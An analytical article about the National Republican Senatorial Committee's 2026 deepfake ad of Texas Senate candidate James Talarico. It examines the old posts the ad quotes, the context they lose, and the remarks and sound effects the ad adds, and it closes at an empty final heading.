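# The National Republican Senatorial Committee's deepfake ad of James Talarico: how it was made, what it says, and how it was labeled and distributed

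## The committee, the candidate and the week of the release

On March 11, 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) released an 85-second online ad about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a US Senate seat in Texas. For more than a minute, it shows a deepfake of Talarico, in a blazer and an open-collared shirt, reading his old social media posts to the camera and congratulating himself on them. A deepfake is realistic AI-generated video or audio of a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do on camera. PolitiFact (2026) later confirmed that Talarico wrote the posts, but he never recorded the reading.

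The NRSC, which reporters often call the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, works to elect Republicans to the US Senate. It sometimes takes sides in primaries. In Texas it backed the sitting senator, John Cornyn, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026).

Talarico, then 36, was a state representative from the Austin area. He had taught at a middle school in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013, which The Texas Tribune (2026) credited with drawing him into politics. In 2018 he flipped a swing district in the suburb of Round Rock and at 29 became the youngest member of the Texas House. He is also a seminarian who finished a master's degree in theological studies in May 2025 and hopes to become a Presbyterian minister.

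Most people outside Talarico's district knew him from video clips. According to The Texas Tribune's *James Talarico’s progressive take on Christianity made him an online sensation* (2025), some of his first viral TikTok videos showed him arguing with Republican colleagues over a bill to put the Ten Commandments in classrooms, and millions watched his sermons. By September 2025 he had 1.2 million followers on TikTok, where the Texas Democratic Party had 73,000. The podcast host Joe Rogan, who had endorsed Donald Trump in 2024, told Talarico on air that he "needs to run for president." Talarico ran for the Senate on a message that mixed scripture with attacks on billionaires.

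### The race in March 2026

Talarico won the March 3 Democratic primary, defeating Jasmine Crockett, a Dallas congresswoman known nationally for her sharp attacks on Republicans. He had a little over 53 percent of the vote when the Associated Press called the race early on March 4 (Roll Call, 2026). He had outspent Crockett on television by more than four to one, and in February he had gained a burst of attention and donations when CBS decided not to air his interview with the late-night host Stephen Colbert (Beaumont and Weissert, *Talarico defeats Crockett in heated primary*, AP, 2026). The general election still looked hard for any Democrat. Trump had carried Texas by almost 14 points in 2024, and no Democrat had won a Senate race there since 1988.

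The Republican primary the same night produced no nominee. Cornyn took 42 percent, the state attorney general Ken Paxton 41 percent and Representative Wesley Hunt 14 percent, according to KSAT's *Texas U.S. Senate election results in the March 2026 primary* (2026). Since nobody reached 50 percent, Cornyn and Paxton went to a runoff on May 26. Cornyn and his allies had already spent at least $64 million on television since July. Senate Republican leaders wanted Cornyn to win, Beaumont and Weissert wrote, because they feared that Paxton, whom the state senate had acquitted of corruption charges in a 2023 impeachment trial, would make the seat harder and more expensive to defend. Together, the two parties' contests were the most expensive Senate primary on record, and national Republicans worried that a long runoff would take money away from other states.

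When the NRSC released its ad, the Democrats had a candidate, but the Republicans would not have one for another eleven weeks. Cornyn, the committee's choice, had finished one point ahead of Paxton. An attack on Talarico would be useful whichever Republican won, and the committee's transcript of the ad mentions neither man. This may have been a reason for the ad, but that is an inference from the calendar, and the committee did not give it as one. Paxton won the runoff, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported the next day. Talarico won the seat in November, and Cobler (2026), in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*, called his victory the end of a 38-year drought for his party.

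### The posts before the ad

Republicans began sharing Talarico's old posts as soon as he won the primary. Just after the vote, the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, published *'Every White American' Spreads the 'Virus' of Racism*, a list of six of them. Two, on pronouns and on God being "non-binary," later appeared in the NRSC's ad. According to another AP report, *Texas has its own Zohran Mamdani* (Cooper, 2026), by March 6 conservatives were going through years of posts and recordings and uploading clips. The long podcast interviews and constant posting that had made Talarico famous also gave his critics "hours and hours of material to mine."

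One person who shared the posts was Chris LaCivita, a Republican consultant then working for a pro-Cornyn super PAC (an outside political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums). He picked out a 2021 post in which Talarico called "radicalized white men" the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, and suggested that it was "great ad copy." Within a week, it was the first post read by the synthetic Talarico in the NRSC's ad. There is no evidence that the NRSC took the idea from LaCivita, and many other Republicans were searching the same old posts. The Texas Tribune (2026) quoted attacks that week from Governor Greg Abbott, Senator Ted Cruz, two members of Congress and the White House aide Stephen Miller, among others. Trump also told Politico that Talarico was "a terribly weak candidate."

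In the Tribune's view, Republicans aimed to weaken Talarico's appeal to voters outside his own party. His campaign depended on that appeal in a state as Republican as Texas, and his soft-spoken manner and frequent use of Bible verses were a large part of it. The old posts let Republicans argue that this manner was misleading. Some of the clips supported that argument only after editing. Talarico had said the southern border should be like a front porch, with a welcome mat out front "and a lock on the door," but Cooper found a version in circulation that ended before he mentioned the lock.

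The NRSC's ad draws only on written posts, several from 2021 and one from 2013. It leaves out other material that Republicans were sharing: a 2020 thread in which Talarico compared racism to a virus, his remark in a committee hearing that there are six biological sexes, and his state campaign's donation to a group that wanted to move money out of the Austin police budget.

In his victory speech on March 4, Talarico predicted that opponents would call him a radical leftist and a fake Christian. After his old posts resurfaced, he told The New York Times that he still held the principles behind them, though he "probably would have said them differently."

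In its press release for the ad, the NRSC described the posts as "recently resurfaced." That is fair for the ones on the Free Beacon's list but a stretch for the thread about radicalization, which had been in the national news half a year earlier. In September 2025, the month Talarico entered the Senate race, Fox News published a story that contrasted his calls for civility with his older, angrier posts. The story quoted two passages from the thread that the ad also uses. It led with the line about radicalized white men, which Talarico wrote after a gunman killed eight people at Atlanta-area spas in March 2021. In the other passage, from later in the thread, he called himself "susceptible to the same radicalization."

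The NRSC's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, also gave Fox News a statement for that story, calling Talarico one of many "extremist, far-left Democrats" and predicting that Texans would never elect him to statewide office. She was complaining about different remarks, on Republicans and Christian nationalism, so her statement does not prove that the committee had already singled out the thread. But its press office was commenting on Talarico's old posts six months before the ad, for an article built around two of the passages the ad later used.

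The oldest post, from 2013, about a Planned Parenthood march that Talarico attended as a teenager, is the only one whose route into the ad is unclear. It is not in the Fox News story, the Free Beacon's list or the Tribune's rundown of individual attacks, although the Tribune described the ad as a reading of posts that Republicans had "recirculated over the past week." It may have circulated with the others, or the committee's researchers may have found it themselves. A Texan who followed politics closely could have seen most of the ad's other source material before March 11, so the NRSC was adding a face and a voice to familiar text.

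### The committee's earlier synthetic ads

The NRSC had released a similar video five months earlier, on October 17, 2025, during a long federal government shutdown. The 30-second ad targeted Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, who had told the news site Punchbowl News that "every day gets better for us." Punchbowl had published the remark only as text. The ad shows an AI-generated Schumer saying the words and grinning. According to WUFT's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), an NPR report, Schumer had gone on to explain that his party had expected a fight over health care and had prepared for it. The ad omits that explanation. In the NRSC transcript, the generated Schumer says the line twice, alongside a narrator and clips of reporters and Republican politicians discussing the harm the shutdown was doing.

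The committee's defense was that it had invented nothing. "These are Chuck Schumer's own words," Rodriguez told NPR, and the press release described the ad as "visualizing" his comment. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley who studies manipulated media, disagreed. He said that if the committee had only wanted to use the quotation, it could have laid the text over a picture of Schumer, as campaigns often do. The AP's account, the Daily Herald's *GOP turns Schumer print quotes into AI-generated video*, pointed to the final shot, a close-up of Schumer with a wide grin, as "artistic license." This seems right, because Punchbowl's text showed Schumer's words but not how he looked saying them. Much of the ad's effect comes from the grin, which makes a remark about strategy look like pleasure at the shutdown. The NRSC repeated its defense almost word for word in March,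 when it wrote that it had used AI "to visualize Talarico reading his own words."

The committee had used AI before its Schumer ad. It released an AI music video in September 2025, and in October it released "No Thanks, Janet," an ad about Governor Janet Mills of Maine, who was about to enter her state's Senate race. The NRSC disclosed that it had generated the ad "in part" with AI but did not specify which part. In the transcript, a narrator lists complaints about Mills while a series of unnamed speakers thank her sarcastically, and Mills herself has two short lines. Another ad simulated a group chat among Democrats, according to a Politico article quoted in Common Dreams' *'This Should Be Illegal'* (2026).

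NOTUS, a political news site, put the NRSC's earlier AI ads at a few thousand views each, while the Schumer video had almost 500,000 on X by the afternoon of its release. Much of the attention was hostile, including from some reporters at right-leaning publications. Ramsey Touchberry of the Washington Examiner called the video a "slippery slope" and wrote that he had not seen the committee go as far as a fake video of an opponent before. Rodriguez answered the critics on X: "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose."

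In December the NRSC released a second ad on Mills, a mock commercial for "The Janet Mills Collection," which relied heavily on AI-generated video, according to *AI-Driven Attack Ad Puts Maine Governor Janet Mills at Center* (Harikrishnan, 2025). This time the NRSC press release did not mention AI. The only speaker in the transcript is a female narrator, so the synthetic Mills did not talk. By April 2026 the committee had made more than half a dozen AI-generated ads against Democrats, including one with a video game theme about the Senate candidates in Michigan, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Republicans told Axios they used AI because such ads are cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials.

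Texans had also seen synthetic politicians before March 11, mostly in ads that Republicans aimed at one another. In *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, CNN's Dale described a Paxton ad in which a fake Cornyn dances with Crockett, and a Cornyn ad that showed a fake Hunt holding a Pomeranian to call Hunt a "show dog." Few viewers are likely to have mistaken either scene for news footage, but the Talarico ad is much less far-fetched because it shows a man in a blazer reading from his own posts.

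Dale wrote that the NRSC had made other AI ads in the previous year, but none in which a phony candidate spoke "in a lifelike manner for so long." In the committee's transcripts, the synthetic Schumer says the same six words twice, while the synthetic Talarico speaks about 170 words and the narrator does little more than introduce him and sign off. Every word the synthetic Schumer speaks had already appeared in print as a quotation from Schumer, whereas the synthetic Talarico reads the posts and also comments on them. Dale wrote that there is no evidence the real Talarico ever made those comments.

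## The old posts and what the ad left out

The synthetic Talarico reads aloud five passages, about 140 words in all, that the real Talarico wrote. Where a news outlet has quoted the same lines, the wording matches the NRSC's transcript, so the problem with this part of the ad is how the committee selected and arranged the passages, not misquotation. Two of the five passages come from a single thread of posts. The ad places two posts about transgender people between them and omits the sentences that opened the thread.

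| Place in the ad | Date | Subject | Occasion | Missing from the ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 16–18, 2021 | "Radicalized white men" | Atlanta-area spa shootings | The victims; the Homeland Security report |
| 2 | Unknown | Pronouns on business cards | Unknown | Nothing, as far as is known |
| 3 | Probably 2021, day unknown | "God is non-binary" | Debate over school sports and transgender students | The bill; the argument from Genesis |
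| 4 | March 16–18, 2021 | "There but for the grace of God go I" | Same thread as the first reading | Online algorithms; the plan for diversity teaching |
| 5 | January 2013 | The 2004 March for Women's Lives | A video Talarico had seen | The video |

The selected posts fit how Republican attacks portrayed Talarico that week, which The Texas Tribune summarized as "anti-White, obsessed with gender and inadequately masculine." The thread provides the material on race, the business cards and the line about God provide the material on gender, and his memory of being the only boy at a women's march perhaps provides the material on masculinity. The Tribune noted that this was an abrupt change for Talarico, whose critics in the Democratic primary had just been accusing him of insensitivity on race.

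### "Radicalized white men"

The ad's first reading is one sentence: "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country." Talarico wrote it after the spa shootings of March 16, 2021, and preceded it with three fragments that the ad leaves out. Fox News quoted them in its 2025 story: "Black Americans in a church. Mexican Americans in a store," and finally Asian Americans in a spa. The first two almost certainly refer to the killings at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015 and at a Walmart in El Paso in 2019.

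Michael Karlis, who defended Talarico in the San Antonio Current after the Fox News story, treated the fragments and the sentence as a single tweet. If that is right, the NRSC cut fifteen words out of a post here, rather than just choosing one post from a series. Someone who has just read about three groups of victims will take the next sentence as a conclusion about the men who killed them. The ad leaves out the victims, so the sentence sounds like an opinion about white men that Talarico happened to hold.

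In his next post, Talarico gave his evidence, telling readers not to take his word for it but to "listen to Trump's own Department of Homeland Security." The post survives on the University of Pittsburgh's *James Talarico* page, part of an online archive of state legislators' posts. The archive's coverage of his posts on that topic stops at March 18, 2021, so he wrote the thread no more than two days after the shootings.

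The post linked to a CNN article about a report the department produced during Trump's first term. According to the Tribune, the department had found white supremacist extremists to be the deadliest domestic terror threat in the country. This supports most of what Talarico wrote, but the department classified attackers by ideology, while he described them by race and sex. Although the two descriptions cover many of the same people, a voter could accept the department's finding and still dislike his wording.

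Karlis went further and argued that federal officials had confirmed the post. His evidence was a Homeland Security report from May 2021, two months too late to be the one Talarico cited. By his account, that report placed white supremacist terrorism among the greatest threats to national security, which is a weaker claim than Talarico's. The earlier report, which Talarico did cite, is better support. The NRSC left it out of the ad, though it came from a Republican administration and might have been the part of the thread that Republican viewers found hardest to dismiss.

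### The business cards

In the second reading, Talarico calls the Texas Capitol a place that "can be a hostile environment for our trans neighbors." He announces that his office is the first in the building's history to "add pronouns to our official business cards," which he describes as a small way of telling trans Texans that they are welcome. The ad seems to quote this post in full.

The post's exact date is unknown. The Washington Free Beacon reproduced it after the primary, under the label "Pronoun trailblazer," but gave no date. Talarico first won his House seat in 2018, so the post cannot be older than that. It is also unclear why he wrote it, and the claim to be first is his own.

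The NRSC's press release described the post as "bragging." This is unkind but not unreasonable, since a politician who announces that his office is the first to do something is usually claiming credit for it. A conservative super PAC also used the post in its first ad against Talarico, according to a transcript in *Conservative Super PAC Releases Their First Anti-James Talarico Ad*, from the broadcast clip archive Grabien. The narrator calls Talarico a "new Texas trailblazer" and quotes him as claiming to be first "in the history of Texas." This is less accurate than the NRSC's version, because Talarico had written only about the Capitol.

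Context does little to soften this post for a voter who dislikes the practice, because Talarico already explained in the post why he adopted it.

### "God is non-binary"

The third reading begins, "Over and over Christians used scripture to justify bullying trans kids," and continues with Talarico's answer, "I told them in my faith, God is non-binary." The Free Beacon dated the remark to 2021, but the day he posted it is unknown.

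He also said it on the floor of the Texas House. According to the Tribune, he was opposing legislation that would require K-12 students to play on sports teams matching their biological sex. The House debated such a measure, House Bill 25, on October 14, 2021. He very probably spoke during that debate, which takes up more than thirty pages of the Texas House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2021).

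Representative Swanson, the bill's lead author, argued that it stopped nobody from playing sports and only required students to compete by biological sex. Representative M. González, an opponent, said the bill would harm children who were already in danger. She cited figures that 29.7 percent of transgender students had attempted suicide, compared with 7.3 percent of other students. Talarico offered an amendment that would have accepted the sex stated on a student's birth certificate or another government record and deleted the bill's test of whether a certificate was correct. The amendment failed, 51 to 78. Equality Texas (2021), an LGBTQ advocacy group, announced the same day that the House had passed the bill, and a version of it became law later that year.

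*After Being Asked About ‘God’s Sausage,’ James Talarico Says Christians Don’t Care*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, quotes a long extract from Talarico's speech. The article wrongly describes the bill as a restriction on sex-change operations for children, but the extract shows how Talarico reached the line. He told the House that he had listened to 15 hours of committee testimony, and that the worst part was how many Christians had "used scripture to justify hurting children." He added that a member had defended an amendment that same day in the name of God's law.

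He then said that the first two lines of Genesis use two Hebrew words for God, a masculine noun for divinity and a feminine noun for spirit. He concluded from this that "God is both masculine and feminine and everything in between," and that God is nonbinary. The Tribune also reported that he called trans children God's children, made in God's image, and said there was nothing wrong with them.

The post is much shorter than the speech. "Hurting children" has become "bullying trans kids," and the argument from Genesis is gone. The post does include the words "in my faith," which make the claim sound more like a personal belief than doctrine. If Talarico wrote the post after the speech, as the past tense suggests, he made most of the cuts himself and the NRSC used what remained. Still, nobody in the ad mentions a bill or school sports, so viewers can't tell which Christians he meant.

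The other side also made a religious argument in 2021. Late in the same debate, Representative Schaefer rose to "clarify a couple of points from the Book of Genesis." He read the verse in which God creates people male and female, and told the House that "God has a design" for the family.

Talarico has defended the line several times. In a statement to the Tribune in February 2026, he cited Paul's statement in Galatians that there is "neither male nor female" in Christ, and said that anyone with a problem should take it up with Paul. After the primary, he told The Bulwark's podcast that he had been "provocative," but that most Christians believe God is beyond gender. In another exchange that year, transcribed in Grabien's *Talarico*, he said he had meant that "you can't use human categories to define God."

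Saying that God is beyond gender is a more cautious claim than the one he made in 2021. It attributes no gender to God, whereas his earlier description of God as masculine, feminine and everything in between attributes every gender. The verse from Galatians also supports his point less directly than he suggests, because Paul was writing about believers, not God.

Conservative critics noticed the difference. In *FLASHBACK*, an article for The Post Millennial, Roberto Wakerell-Cruz agreed that in mainstream Christian doctrine God has no body and no sex. He thought this counted against Talarico, since a being outside human categories cannot be on a gender spectrum. That is a good objection to the speech, but it has much less force against the later explanation, in which Talarico made nearly the same point.

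A writer in The Daily Signal, another conservative outlet, argued that placing God anywhere but male on the spectrum "dishonors him," because God the Son became male and spoke of God as his father, and scripture uses male pronouns for God. The writer sympathized with Talarico's wish to protect the vulnerable but thought he had misidentified the bullies. The writer considered telling a little boy that he is really a girl the worst kind of bullying.

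The full speech would have offended critics like these even more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that conservative evangelicals were dismayed at Talarico's use of biblical text to justify positions they found morally reprehensible. Its examples included the "nonbinary" line and his claim on Joe Rogan's podcast, made in defense of abortion rights, that God had asked for Mary's consent before she became pregnant. These Christians were offended that he argued from scripture at all for such conclusions, and he does so at greater length in the speech than in the post.

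Republican politicians had a simpler reason to like the line: it is short and sounds strange. Representative Ronny Jackson said that even Beto O'Rourke, the party's nominee for governor in 2022, had never said anything so "bizarre." The Tribune also brought up O'Rourke, whose vow to take away AR-15 rifles had hurt him in that race. Talarico later shifted his position on the policy behind the speech. He told Fox News that he opposed trans athletes in girls' sports "if it risks safety or fairness," according to The Texas Tribune's *In reversal, James Talarico says he opposes trans athletes in girls’ sports*. The Tribune contrasted this with positions he had taken in the Texas House.

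### Back to the thread

The fourth reading returns to the March 2021 thread, though viewers can't learn this from the transcript. It begins "There but for the grace of God go I" and continues "As a white man, I'm susceptible to the same radicalization." Talarico goes on to say that he was lucky to encounter diversity when he was young and to have teachers of "equality, inclusion, and justice," and that "not every young white boy is so lucky." The Tribune quoted the passage in the same words.

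In the thread, "the same radicalization" refers to the radicalization of the men who commit mass shootings. In the ad, viewers have just heard about Christians, scripture and trans children, and have to think back past two other posts to find what "same" could refer to. Some may have connected it with the Christians. The NRSC is very unlikely to have wanted that, and there is no evidence that anyone heard it that way, but the sentence loses its original meaning in the new order.

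Separating this passage from the sentence about the terrorist threat also weakens the first reading's best defense. Talarico counts himself among the white men who might have gone wrong, which makes sense only if radicalization comes from particular influences and isn't a trait of white men in general. Heard soon after that sentence, the passage would have qualified it. Two unrelated posts in between are enough to spoil that effect. The passage then sounds like a new complaint about whiteness, an impression the echo voice reinforces by repeating the words "White boy."

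The thread also discussed causes and remedies, which the ad left out. Talarico wrote that online platforms "stoke hate for profit" and that their algorithms soon lead users "from funny memes to white nationalist propaganda." As a former teacher, he thought public schools had to respond. He said he was leading legislation to "explicitly teach" diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and to require school districts above a certain size to hire a DEI officer. Neither Fox News nor the Tribune printed the whole thread, so the order of these later posts is uncertain, but he was arguing that young men become dangerous partly through what they see online and that schools can do something about it.

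The passage on algorithms would have helped Talarico. His spokesman, JT Ennis, raised the same theme in September 2025, when he told Fox News that Talarico had for years criticized "billionaire-run algorithms" that radicalize young men, though Ennis did not use the word "white."

The NRSC left out the school proposal, which would probably have hurt Talarico, and kept the sentences about white men and white boys. The Free Beacon had listed "Mandate DEI in schools" among its six posts. Governor Abbott attacked the proposal that week, writing that a large majority of Texas voters opposed Talarico's "crazy DEI mandates" and that considering race or sex in hiring violates the state constitution. A conservative could read the entire thread, accept that Talarico was responding to murders, and still find the proposal a reason to vote against him. It was arguably a better reason than the ones in the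 ad, because it concerned a law he wanted to pass.

### The march in 2004

The last post read in the ad is by far the oldest. In January 2013, Talarico wrote that a video had reminded him of the 2004 March for Women's Lives, which he described as a Planned Parenthood event where he was "the only teenage boy." The video is unknown, but it may have been connected to the fortieth anniversary that month of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that established a constitutional right to abortion.

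Talarico was 36 when the NRSC released its ad and 37 in July 2026, according to The Texas Tribune's directory entry *Texas Rep. James Talarico*, so he was 14 or had just turned 15 when he marched in Washington in April 2004. He was 23 when he wrote the post and had not yet run for office. Nobody in the NRSC's transcript says when he wrote any of the posts, so a listener would not learn that this one was thirteen years old.

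Talarico himself simplified by calling it Planned Parenthood's march, and the NRSC read his words as he wrote them. Planned Parenthood was one of seven sponsors, according to the National Communication Association's *Choice and the 2004 March for Women’s Lives* (2009), a summary of research by Sara Hayden of the University of Montana. The others were the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Organization for Women, the Feminist Majority, NARAL Pro-Choice America, the Black Women's Health Imperative and the National Latina Institute for Reproductive Health.

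The organizers first called it the March for Freedom of Choice. Women of color among them persuaded their colleagues to change the name, as part of an effort to put access to doctors, education and family planning alongside legal abortion. Many people marched in family groups, some with signs identifying them as fathers or sisters "for choice," so Talarico was surely not the only teenage boy there. He probably meant the phrase as a joke about how he had felt.

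None of this is likely to have mattered to a Texan who opposes abortion, because the march supported abortion rights whoever sponsored it, and Talarico remembered it fondly. But the name Planned Parenthood is useful in a Republican ad in a way that a list of seven sponsors would not be, and the NRSC could quote Talarico using it.

### The posts in the NRSC's press release

The committee was less careful in its press release than in the ad. The synthetic Talarico reads the word "radicalized," as Talarico wrote it. The release's opening paragraph leaves the word out, describing the same post as "calling white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat to our country." Without "radicalized," a claim about extremists becomes a claim about every white man in the United States. The echo voice in the ad also drops the word by repeating only "White men," but viewers have already heard the full sentence.

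The release also omits "in my faith" from Talarico's statement that "God is non-binary." This is a smaller change, and he has little reason to object to it, since he had said the same thing in the House without that qualification.

Samantha Cantrell, the committee's regional press secretary, made broader charges in the same release, predicting that voters would reject Talarico's "extreme statements praising transgenderism, twisting Christian beliefs, and advocating for open borders." The first two charges are hostile descriptions of posts in the ad. Talarico had made the second charge against Republican colleagues in 2021, when he accused them of twisting the Bible to justify hurting children.

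The charge about open borders has no basis in the ad, because none of the five posts mentions the border or immigration. Cantrell may have had Talarico's wider record in mind. A spokesman for the Republican National Committee also accused Talarico of supporting open borders, and Abbott said he had voted for "open border policies." The positions the Tribune attributed to Talarico are more moderate. He wanted to reform the asylum system, improve detection at ports of entry and give some unauthorized migrants a path to legal status, and he thought immigration agents should prioritize deporting criminals. His campaign website promised both to welcome strangers and to "keep people out who mean to do us harm." A Republican could fairly call some of these positions too lenient, but they don't amount to open borders, because they would still keep some people out.

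## The invented remarks, the echo voice and the scream

The ad's script is about 200 words long and has three speakers. An off-screen narrator opens and closes the ad in 23 words. The synthetic Talarico speaks 173 words, of which 143 come from the real Talarico's posts. The other 30 make up six short remarks about the posts, none of which has a known source. A second off-screen voice, the echo voice, repeats a word or two after some of the posts, for a total of five words.

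Between the narrator's two lines, the NRSC transcript runs in this order:

| Post | Words from the post | Invented remark before it | Echo voice | Invented remark after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radicalized white men" | 12 | "Oh I remember this one" | "White men" | "So true, so true" |
| Pronouns on business cards | 43 | "Oh I love this one too!" | None | None |
| "God is non-binary" | 20 | "Oh this one is touching" | "#txlege" | None |
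| "There but for the grace of God go I" | 48 | None | "White boy" | "Should have been a preacher" |
| The 2004 march | 20 | "Oh and best for last!" | None | None |

An invented remark comes before or after every post, so viewers always hear how Talarico supposedly feels about it. The sentence about radicalized white men is the shortest of the five readings and the only one with a remark both before and after it.

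The transcript isn't an exact record of the soundtrack. Dale heard the synthetic Talarico say "so touching" where the transcript has only "touching," which would bring the invented words to 31 but hardly change the proportions. The transcript also misspells Talarico's name in one of the speaker labels and omits two sounds that at least one viewer heard.

### A "dramatic reading"

The narrator begins, "And now a dramatic reading of James Talarico's most memorable tweets." The phrase "dramatic reading" comes from comedy, where a performer reads something slight, such as a pop lyric, with great solemnity. People were already doing this with tweets in Twitter's early years. *Twits* (Beale, 2009) recommended a Washington Post video series of dramatic readings of celebrities' posts.

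A viewer who hears the narrator knows to expect a performance, probably a mocking one, but can't tell from the line who is performing. In the usual version of the joke, the person reading the posts aloud is plainly not their author. Here he looks and sounds like the author, so a viewer could conclude that Talarico had agreed to read out his old posts for a laugh. Common Dreams wrote that, apart from the small watermark, there was "no indication that the video is a fabrication." That is nearly right, since the narrator's line hints that somebody is joking but not that the man on the screen is artificial.

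People who start watching partway through miss even that hint. They see a man talking fondly about his posts, and have only the on-screen text to go by until the narrator returns in the closing seconds to say, "And that concludes our dramatic reading." The word "our" is the only spoken sign that somebody other than Talarico staged the reading, and the narrator never explains who it refers to.

### What the six remarks add

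Four of the six remarks begin with "Oh." Together, the remarks portray Talarico as pleased with himself as he looks through his old posts.

Of the invented remarks, "Oh I remember this one" adds the least. It is the closest the script comes to indicating that the posts are old, and in it the deepfake Talarico acknowledges the first post as his.

"So true, so true" is the most consequential of the invented remarks because in it the synthetic Talarico declares that a post is correct. In the others, he is fond of his posts or pleased with himself. The real Talarico wrote the post within two days of a mass shooting. Five years later, the synthetic one agrees with it at once, without any of the explanation that surrounded it in the thread. He speaks just after the echo voice says "White men," so he seems to be agreeing with those two words as much as with the sentence he has read.

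The deepfake introduces the post about business cards with "Oh I love this one too!" The word "too" implies that Talarico also loves his sentence about terrorism in the previous post.

The ad has Talarico say "Oh this one is touching" before the post about Christians who used scripture against trans children. A reader might well find the story touching, too, but calling his own story touching makes him look vain. Viewers who dislike the post will probably find the vanity worse than the opinion.

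"Should have been a preacher" is an invented joke about Talarico's life that only half fits, since he has preached sermons for years and still hopes to be ordained. But it suits the attacks Republicans were making that week. The Texas Tribune quoted Representative Brandon Gill, who answered one of Talarico's sermons with the biblical warning about false prophets in sheep's clothing. It also quoted Josh Howerton, the pastor of a Dallas megachurch, who said that progressivism will "hollow out your religion and wear it like a skin suit" and that Talarico did exactly this. The invented remark is much gentler, but it still encourages viewers to hear the preceding passage, about luck and diversity, as a sermon by a man who admires his own preaching.

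The fake Talarico says "Oh and best for last!" about the post on the 2004 march, ranking it above the other four. The real Talarico wrote one sentence about the march, in 2013, and there is no evidence that he considers it his best post. The remark does what a Republican strategist would want by making Planned Parenthood the climax of the ad.

The committee's press release accuses Talarico of "bragging," which fits only his post about the business cards. The invented remarks make him appear to brag about all five passages, including two from a thread about murders.

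The passage that begins "There but for the grace of God go I" is the only one without an introduction. The synthetic Talarico starts it right after the echo voice says "#txlege." Someone listening without watching the screen could easily take it for the rest of the post about God and trans children.

The ad displays the text of the posts as the synthetic Talarico reads them, so an attentive viewer can see that "So true, so true" is not part of a post. But the display doesn't reveal that the remark was invented. It sounds like a comment Talarico made while filming the ad rather than in 2021. The transcript is less clear than the video on this point because the committee printed posts and remarks inside the same quotation marks, with nothing to separate them.

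### The echo voice

The first echo, "White men," leaves out "radicalized," just as the NRSC's press release did, so the omission may not have been an accident of timing or rhythm. "White boy" comes from a sympathetic sentence in which Talarico regrets that not every young white boy has been as lucky as he was. On its own, it sounds like a jeer. The posts contain the word "white" three times, and the echo voice adds two more.

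The hashtag "#txlege" is different because the synthetic Talarico doesn't say it before the echo voice does. People on Twitter use the tag for the Texas Legislature, and the real Talarico used it too. In the University of Pittsburgh archive, it ends a post announcing his bill to cap the price of insulin at $50 a month. The post about God probably ended with it too. If so, the echo voice is finishing the post, and the ad contains one more word that Talarico wrote.

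The hashtag may be in the script only because it is mildly funny to hear a solemn voice read it out. It is also the only clue in the spoken script that Talarico was describing an argument in the legislature. Texans who follow state politics online would recognize it, but most other people would not know what it meant.

Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) says the echo voice "whispers" the words "white men," while Max Flugrath, in The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops*, calls it "a deep, hollow reverb voice." Both may describe the same effect, since an editor can add reverberation to a whisper.

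A bigger disagreement is over which words the voice repeats. Flugrath reported that it also repeats "pronouns," which is not among the three echoes in the transcript. The word occurs in the post about the business cards, where the transcript shows no sound effect. With "pronouns" added, each of the first four readings would have an echo, and the fifth would have the scream that Flugrath also reported. This regular pattern makes his account believable. The committee may have typed the transcript from an earlier version of the script, or left out effects it considered decoration.

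### The scream

According to The Bulwark, the ad "culminates with the viral 'FAHH' meme-scream," which comes after the post about the Planned Parenthood march. The scream is not in the transcript, and Reuters, CNN, Common Dreams, the Tribune and the Washington Examiner did not mention it in their reports on the ad. The evidence for it is a description by one opinion writer, Flugrath. He named the particular sound and said where it came, so he is unlikely to have imagined it, though a second source would make his account more secure.

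Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, traced the sound to Taileons, a video streamer who said he recorded it in 2024. He used it regularly in his own videos, and in late August and September 2025 other people spread it across TikTok, adding it to footage of football and fighting games and competing to imitate it. One imitation drew more than 7.6 million views in a week. According to the encyclopedia, Taileons was shouting an exaggerated "fuck." Another meme site's entry, *Fahh*, describes a burst of about one second, "between a shout and an exasperated sigh," that people use as a punchline in compilations of failures.

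Flugrath called the scream a 2025 TikTok trend for "painful hits and epic fails," which accurately describes the craze but not the recording. In the ad, the failure would be Talarico's presence at the march as a teenage boy. The editors contradict the synthetic Talarico by playing the scream immediately after he calls this post the best of all. No viewer would think the scream was Talarico's own reaction, but the six remarks pass as his comments on himself.

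TikTok users who had heard the sound throughout the autumn of 2025 would understand the joke immediately, but a 60-year-old Republican in Lubbock would probably hear a man shouting for no reason.

Flugrath, a Democratic strategist at the voting rights group Fair Fight Action, thought the sounds had a more serious purpose. His article advises Democrats on how to beat ads like this one. In his view, the NRSC wanted to make Talarico, who comes across as a normal, grounded teacher, seem "subtly 'off'" rather than debate his ideas. He argued that the echoes mark Talarico as "culturally suspect," that the posts displayed over his mouth make him harder to read, and that the scream turns "conviction into cringe."

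He based this on *The Political Brain* (2007), in which the psychologist Drew Westen argues that voters respond to tone, music and voice before they consider policy. Westen's examples include the 1988 ad about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who committed violent crimes while on a weekend furlough, and a 2000 Republican ad that flashed the word "RATS" on screen.

Flugrath's only evidence of the committee's intentions is the ad itself. The comparison with "RATS" also seems weak, because that word appeared too briefly for most viewers to notice, whereas anyone with the sound on can hear an echo or a scream. A simpler explanation is that the editors were trying to make a funny ad that would spread online. Flugrath could still be right about the result, because an echo that repeats "white men" makes those words easier to remember.

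He was less consistent about whether the method works. Later in the same article, he wrote that Republicans had "essentially cut a trailer for Talarico's core values," because the posts condemn violence and defend trans people. The ad would have that effect only on viewers who listened to the posts and ignored the noises around them. Some may have done so, particularly those who already agreed with Talarico.

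### "Talarico's real words"

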